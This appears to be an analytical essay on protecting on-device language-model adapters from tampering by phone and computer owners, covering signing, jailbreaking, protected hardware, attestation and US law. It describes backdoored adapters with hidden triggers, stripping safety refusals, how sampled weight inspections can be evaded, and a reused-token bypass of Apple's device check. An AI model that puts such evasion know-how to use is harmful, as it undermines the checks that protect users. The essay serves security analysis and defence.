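A platform can be stricter by accepting only adapters that it has tested and signed itself. This would stop a developer from submitting a harmless adapter for review and substituting another later, which a yes-or-no entitlement for the app doesn't prevent. But an adapter with a hidden trigger could still pass the test, as could either of two adapters that are harmful only when combined. The platform would also have to repeat its tests after each update to the base model, and developers would have to wait for approval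 before releasing a fix.

Apple ended support for developers' adapters with version 27. Doing so removes the official route for hostile and useful adapters alike, but developers can still include a whole model of their own.

### The owner of a locked phone

The owner of a locked phone has the device and the passcode but can't change the software that verifies the system. An ordinary iPhone has no setting to relax the start-up checks, and a locked Android phone starts only if the operating system has a valid signature. The owner therefore can't change an adapter inside the verified system without jailbreaking the phone, which means using a flaw in its software to remove the maker's restrictions. Rollback protection makes jailbreaking harder by preventing the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw.

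Some manufacturers provide an official way to unlock their Android phones. The owner has to confirm the change physically, and unlocking erases the phone's data. After that, the phone shows a warning at each start and runs the operating system even if it lacks a valid signature. The erasure and warnings give a casual user good reason not to unlock the phone, but a determined owner with a backup or a spare phone loses little.

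A device's protections work better for the system than for models inside ordinary apps. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from the United States and China and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% did not encrypt their models. The team used fairly simple methods to extract models from 66% of the apps that did. Encryption protects a model in storage, but these apps had to decrypt it in memory to use it. Developers also shared models, so 18 extracted models affected 347 apps.

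*DEMISTIFY* later concluded that developers' protections were still insufficient. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went beyond extraction in *THEMIS*. They wrote hidden ownership marks into the models of 327 out of 403 Google Play apps and rebuilt the apps with the altered models. They wanted to help developers prove theft, but their experiment shows that somebody with a copy of an app can often change its model without the original training tools.

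These studies mostly involved small models for tasks such as face recognition, not safety-tuned language models. They still suggest that a developer can't rely on the app alone to protect an adapter from the phone's owner. Huang and colleagues consider theft theoretically unsolvable without protection from the system itself. A rebuilt app would lack the original developer's signature, so other people's phones could distinguish it from the real one, but someone could still use it on their own phone.

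### The owner of a computer with adjustable protections

A Mac with an Apple chip starts with protections much like an iPhone's, but its owner may lower them. Apple offers three policies.

| Policy | What the Mac accepts at start-up | Protection against older versions | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Security (default) | Software that Apple signed for that particular Mac | Yes | No lowering of protections |
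| Reduced Security | Software with a general Apple signature | No | Older versions of macOS and other companies' additions to the system's core |
| Permissive Security | Also system software that the owner has built and the Mac has signed locally | No | Turning off System Integrity Protection |

Apple states that anyone with an administrator's name and password can always choose the policy. The person has to be at the machine, so malware can't make the change by itself. The setting therefore stops most outside attackers but not the owner.

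Lowering the protections makes the system's core much easier to compromise, and some decryption keys become unavailable if the owner runs a custom core. The Eclectic Light Company's *Mastering Secure Boot on Apple silicon* (2024) warns of significant penalties and says that reversing the change may take more work. However, each installed copy of macOS has its own policy, so an owner could keep one fully protected copy for everyday use and a second for experiments on the same Mac.

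Even with the protections off, the owner might have to find and change whatever code verifies Apple's adapters. None of the outside observers of macOS tried this, so it is unknown how much work this would take. But once the owner controls the whole operating system, a check that runs inside it can only delay them.

### Moving the check into protected hardware

Many phone chips have a protected area, called TrustZone on Arm chips, that runs its own small operating system. The main operating system can't read or change this area. If the adapter loader ran there, an owner who took over the main operating system would still not control the check.

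A whole language model is large for such an area. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on a small development board. With a simple design, a model with 8 billion weights needed an extra 11.6 seconds to start and another 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt, because it couldn't use the board's AI processor. An improved design lends memory and the AI processor to the protected area only when the model needs them. Depending on the model and task, models protected this way took an average of 5.2% to 28.3% longer than unprotected ones to produce the first token, and generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly.

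Wang and colleagues designed their isolation to stop people from stealing a model, not from changing its adapter. It could also protect an adapter check, but they did not test that. They excluded physical attacks on the memory, which a device's owner can attempt more easily than a remote attacker.

Zhang and colleagues leave the model outside the protected area and inspect it repeatedly while it runs. They first adjust the model's weights slightly so that each layer contains a hidden mark. The protected area then requests a random selection of layers at regular intervals and looks for the marks. If one is missing, it resets the device. If someone has altered t of the model's L layers and each inspection samples k, the chance of escaping r inspections is

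P = (C(L − t, k) / C(L, k))^r

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a model with 32 layers, four of which are sampled each time, a change to eight layers escapes one inspection about 30% of the time and five inspections only 0.2% of the time. A change to a single layer escapes one inspection 87.5% of the time, and still has a 7% chance of escaping 20. If inspections are 200 tokens apart, the model can write 4,000 tokens in that time, several pages of text.

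An adapter that runs alongside the original weights wouldn't change the sampled layers. Zhang and colleagues recognise this attack and add a second defence, which monitors the model's memory and blocks any modification. A phone that swaps adapters often would need an exception for authorised ones. More importantly, their design assumes that the operating system correctly reports which memory the model uses. If it does, the design can catch a replacement model installed by a reseller, but it doesn't cover an owner who has replaced the operating system.

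Servers have had similar protected hardware for longer. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a cloud system that runs a private adapter in an isolated area of an Intel server. The hardware produces a signed report of what it is running (attestation), and the adapter's owner releases the decryption key only if the report matches software that both parties have approved. Even if the hardware is sound, someone has to decide which reports to accept. The test server reported that its platform was out of date, and the researchers set their rules to accept that status anyway.

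Attestation can also let a remote service, such as a bank or an AI company, refuse to serve an owner whose phone has been modified. *Android Verified Boot 2.0*, a set of technical notes, explains that an Android phone's report can include a hash representing its operating system, which the service can compare with a list of known good hashes. The report would reveal a substituted adapter only if it also covered the adapter, since the phone may load it long after starting.

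Apple's servers already check devices in a related way, but researchers at Ohio State University found a way around the check. Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* reports that a Mac receives anonymous tokens after proving that it is genuine Apple hardware, but that the tokens were not tied to that Mac. When the researchers gave one Mac's tokens to another that the service had banned for overuse, the banned Mac regained access. Apple's 26.2 update made the tokens harder to steal, but the researchers say that only tying them to the hardware would solve the problem. Even a perfect remote check would not restrict a model that works offline.

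### Whether locking out owners prevents misuse

The case for signing is strongest where the owner and the maker want the same thing. A changed adapter could make an assistant leak data or mislead its user without any visible sign, and checking the file can prevent this. Refusals can protect owners too. Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Living Off the LLM*, argue that malware could use a language model already on the victim's computer, and that a well-tuned model would resist more than one without restrictions. They recommend treating safety tuning as a security feature, which makes it worth protecting from undetected changes.

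Locks also discourage casual misuse. Even when somebody else has trained a harmful adapter, each owner of a locked device has to get past the lock before using it. Many people who would load a file out of curiosity wouldn't erase their phone or weaken their laptop's security to do it.

The objection to locking the built-in model is that an owner who wants an unrestricted model doesn't need Apple's. They can run an open-weight model, including one whose refusals have already been removed. Oesch and colleagues note that such models circulate for purposes such as creative writing. The built-in model has to fit on a phone, so it is unlikely to contain dangerous information that the best open models lack. Locking it prevents little misuse by a determined owner, but it stops a novelist from loosening the restrictions and makes it harder for researchers to measure how the model behaves with different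 adapters.

This objection is convincing as far as harmful text is concerned. Installing an open model instead takes storage, memory and some effort, so signature checks may deter a few people, but probably not those who pose a serious danger.

One argument for the lock is that a built-in model deserves more protection because it can read personal data and act in other apps. The strength of this argument depends on who swaps the adapter. Owners can already read their own messages and send new ones, so a less restricted assistant mainly lets them do this faster. On a computer, they could get much the same result by connecting an open model to their email. The argument is slightly stronger on a locked phone, where the system may reserve some data and actions for its own model.

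The reply is much stronger when someone other than the user makes the change. A reseller, a partner who knows the passcode or a remote attacker could turn the assistant against its user, and running an open model on their own computer would not give them the same access. But refusals are a poor defence against harmful actions, because forwarding an email or deleting a file is often an ordinary request. Limiting which tools the model may use, as Oesch and colleagues also recommend, and requiring confirmation before important actions would work whichever adapter the device had loaded.

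These arguments better support a default lock that owners can open than a permanent one. Google's Pixel phones already let owners add their own public key, after which the locked phone accepts operating systems signed with either that key or Google's. Only the end user may add a key, they must confirm it physically, and the phone shows a warning whenever it starts a custom system. A similar arrangement for adapters would let owners choose their own while still blocking files from strangers. Its main weakness is that an attacker could trick the owner into adding a hostile key, or add one while alone with an unlocked device.

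### Licences and US law

Legal terms restrict device owners even where the technology doesn't. Apple's licence bans reverse-engineering, which may cover the work needed to get around an adapter check. The usage terms for Apple's AI features let Apple restrict or suspend access for abusive, automated or illegal use, but they have no clause specifically about altering the model. Suspension is a real penalty for features that depend on Apple's servers, but Apple may never learn of an adapter used offline.

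US copyright law generally prohibits breaking digital locks on software, but the Library of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The October 2024 exemptions allow people to jailbreak phones and tablets to run lawfully obtained apps or remove software. It is unclear whether loading a different adapter into a built-in model would qualify. The exemptions do not cancel licence terms or require manufacturers to make jailbreaking possible.
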